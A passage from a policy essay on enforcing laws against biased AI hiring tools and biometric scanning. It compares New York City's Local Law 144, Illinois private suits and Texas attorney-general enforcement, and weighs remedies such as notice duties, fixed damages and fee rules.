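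The law sets no minimum standard, so an employer can publish a very bad result and keep using the tool. It also covers only tools that replace a person's judgment or substantially assist it. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

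For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 trained Cornell University students searched employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each, in October and November 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published a report.

That is not a compliance rate, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, and nobody outside the company can tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only months old. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply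 to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 ratios comparing one group's success rate with another's, only nine fell below the 80% rule of thumb. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market do worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer has a reason to keep a bad audit private, because any rejected applicant who sues under federal discrimination law can use a published ratio as evidence. Fines for a single violation that lasted all year would total at most $547,500, so an employer who put the chance of the city catching it at one in fifty would face an expected fine of about $11,000.

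In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and found 116 public audits from the period to early November 2024. They also report that the audits were very hard to find.

### The comptroller's test calls

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025 and found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but when auditors called the city's 311 helpline to make some, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

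The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Even this comparison makes the system look better than it is, because it covers only companies that had published something.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full, but declined to research why so few people complain or to look for violations that no one had complained about. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

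A change of leadership may matter more than the audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warns employers not to assume that little visible enforcement means low risk. Applicants will depend on the next mayor to maintain these changes.

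### Illinois, New York and Texas compared

The two laws differ in too many other ways to show that private suits work and public enforcement doesn't. A company can owe thousands of dollars for each person affected in Illinois, but only a modest daily fine in New York. An Illinois worker knows that she put her finger on a scanner, whereas a New York job applicant rarely knows that software scored her. The Illinois Act also covers almost any face scan, while New York employers can argue that the law doesn't cover their software.

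The evidence also measures different things, lawsuits in Illinois and published reports in New York, and neither count shows how many companies obey the law. The Illinois Act was also ten years old when *Rosenbach* made it powerful, and New York's law won't be that old until 2033.

Texas is a better comparison, because it has a similar biometric law that only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Facebook users in Illinois sued in 2015. Texas brought its first case under its law in February 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, after the Illinois case had settled. Two years later Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. The money went to the state rather than to the people whose faces Meta had scanned.

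Private plaintiffs in Illinois sued Meta before the Texas attorney general did, but he recovered more. Meta had good reason to fear both kinds of suit, which is consistent with Ring leaving both Texas and Illinois out of its launch.

### Credit files and hotel websites

Older statutes give mixed evidence about whether lawsuits change conduct. Sandra Cortez sued TransUnion for labelling her a possible terrorist and won. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. An appeals court upheld the result in 2010. TransUnion was still matching people by first and last name alone when Sergio Ramirez, who later sued over the same kind of alert, tried to buy a car in 2011, so the $150,000 it owed Cortez was evidently too small to make it change the practice.

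Another credit-reporting case did change the system. In 2008 the three national credit bureaus settled class actions by agreeing to presume that bankruptcy had wiped out certain old debts, instead of reporting them as still owed. This corrected the files of people who had never complained. The court order requiring the change was more valuable than the settlement money.

David Studdert and colleagues (2011) compared US nursing homes' inspection records with the claims against them. Homes with some of the best records had a 40% chance of facing a claim in a given year, compared with 47% for those with some of the worst. If careful companies get sued almost as often as careless ones, lawsuits give them little reason to be careful. This may apply less to claims over a missing consent form, which is much easier to verify than the contested medical facts in nursing home cases.

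Under federal disability law, a customer who sues a business can win an order to remove a barrier and her legal fees, but not damages. Goldberg and Hansen cite a woman who filed more than 600 suits in five years over the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay. They see this as the natural result of letting private lawyers enforce the law.

Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor, blames the opposite cause in *The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies* (2006). He argues that ordinary customers have no reason to sue because they can't win damages, which leaves the lawsuits to serial litigants whose lawyers earn their fees by settling quickly. Both accounts fit the hotel cases, but Bagenstos's also explains why so many inaccessible businesses never face a legal claim.

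### The case against private suits, and the reply

Goldberg and Hansen, who both work at a law firm that defends companies, accept that injured people should be able to sue, but they object to letting uninjured people sue for fixed sums. They argue that companies settle weak cases because a class action could ruin them, and that the lawyers get the benefit. They quote a study of Illinois class actions in which the average payout was $506 per person and $11.5 million for the lawyers.

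That comparison sets one person's share against the fee for a whole class. A class of 50,000 people who each received $506 would have received about $25 million in total. In the Facebook case, the lawyers' share was 15%. Some of the paper's examples are also imprecise. It lists a suit over short Subway sandwiches among those that provoked a 2004 reform in California, but people sued Subway in 2013. An appeals court later threw out the Subway settlement because it gave customers nothing of value, which supports the paper's general complaint but also shows that judges can reject such settlements.

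Their point about settlements that release everyone's claims is stronger. If a settlement over missing notices pays each applicant $50 and releases the employer from all liability, an applicant whom the software actually excluded because of her race could lose a much larger claim without noticing.

The paper argues for enforcement by attorneys general, who can investigate first and let a well-meaning company correct its mistake. California's attorney general said in 2021 that three-quarters of the companies he warned under the state's privacy law had complied. That figure leaves out companies he didn't know about. The paper also predicts that private suits would slow American AI, but it doesn't measure any such effect. Private suits have had a real downside in Illinois, where residents can't buy some products.

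Supporters reply that regulators lack the staff, and Mayuga's testimony supports this. In October 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a bill, the POWER Act, that would let New Yorkers and nonprofits sue over unfair business practices themselves. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue* (2026) quotes the city's enforcement commissioner supporting the bill because the federal government is retreating. The bill covers workers, but the announcement doesn't mention hiring software. In Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits*, defence lawyers call the bill's passage uncertain.

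Supporters also say that affected people know the facts. This is true of a worker who knows that nobody asked for her consent, and of a woman who finds an altered photograph of herself online. It is mostly false of a rejected job applicant or tenant, because the employer or landlord and the software supplier have the scores. Without some duty to disclose, private enforcement therefore suits the first two much better than it suits rejected applicants and tenants.

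### Obstacles that remain

Applicants can't sue over software they don't know about. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who studies hiring algorithms, as saying that rejected applicants are "none the wiser". Requiring notice can address this. According to Cunningham and Witt, from October 2027 Connecticut will require deployers to tell applicants the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of data it analyses. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to state the main reasons for a rejection, so applicants will learn about the tool but not why they were rejected. Illinois also requires notice, but in June 2026 the state postponed the rules on what it must contain.

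A notice requirement should carry its own penalty. In Illinois, an applicant who later discovers that software was used can bring a claim over the missing notice without proving bias, while under New York's law she can only call the helpline.

Fixed damages spare claimants from proving cause when the wrong is a missing notice or consent, as in *Rosenbach*. In a discrimination or injury case, the claimant still has to show what the software did, and she needs the company's evidence to do it. The EU's product liability rules help her get that evidence through court-ordered disclosure and presumptions against companies that refuse.

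A legislature could require employers to keep each job applicant's score, along with voluntarily reported race, sex and age, and let a judge presume bias if the records are missing. With those records, Derek Mobley's lawyers could have calculated selection rates by age. The drawback is that someone would have to protect a large store of sensitive data.

Someone who is not given an explanation may have no loss she can prove. Fixed damages make her claim worth something and make a breach against thousands of people expensive. *Cothron* shows that legislators need to say what they are counting, because liability for the same conduct came to $17 billion when counted per scan and $9.5 million when counted per person. A European consumer group can avoid the difficulty by seeking an injunction in a representative action, which requires no proof of loss.

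In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer. If a lawyer spends 60 hours, at $400 an hour, winning $1,000 for one job applicant, a one-third share of the award pays $333 for $24,000 of work, so no lawyer would take the case. If the employer has to pay a winning applicant's legal fees, the lawyer earns the $24,000, but only if the case succeeds, so lawyers will turn down doubtful cases. In a class action with 5,000 applicants, a third of the awards would be about $1.7 million, and lawyers would compete for the work.

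English courts normally order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs, which helps claimants with strong cases but frightens those with little money. A rule that only the company can be ordered to pay the other side's costs removes that fear.

An arbitration clause that bars class actions can undo the effect a right to sue has on companies, and federal law generally stops states from banning such clauses. The clauses don't bind people who never agreed to anything, like those in Clearview's database, but they may bind applicants who ticked a box.

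A chance to cure lets a company fix a breach before anyone sues. It answers opponents of a right to sue by sparing a small employer a lawsuit over a badly worded notice, but it doesn't remove an obstacle for claimants. It makes sense for mistakes that a company can still correct. A proper notice in June, for example, doesn't help an applicant if the job went to someone else in March.

Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, a company sued under many federal statutes can also avoid paying the plaintiff's legal fees by giving in before judgment. It can break the law until the week before trial, then comply and owe nothing for the plaintiff's lawyer. California's courts, however, award fees when a suit prompted the change.

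California also lets employers reduce their penalties by complying quickly, without ending the worker's claim. Its workers can sue employers for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf. Since 2024, an employer that had already taken all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a worker's notice generally owes at most 15% of the penalty, and one that takes them within 60 days after the notice generally owes at most 30%.
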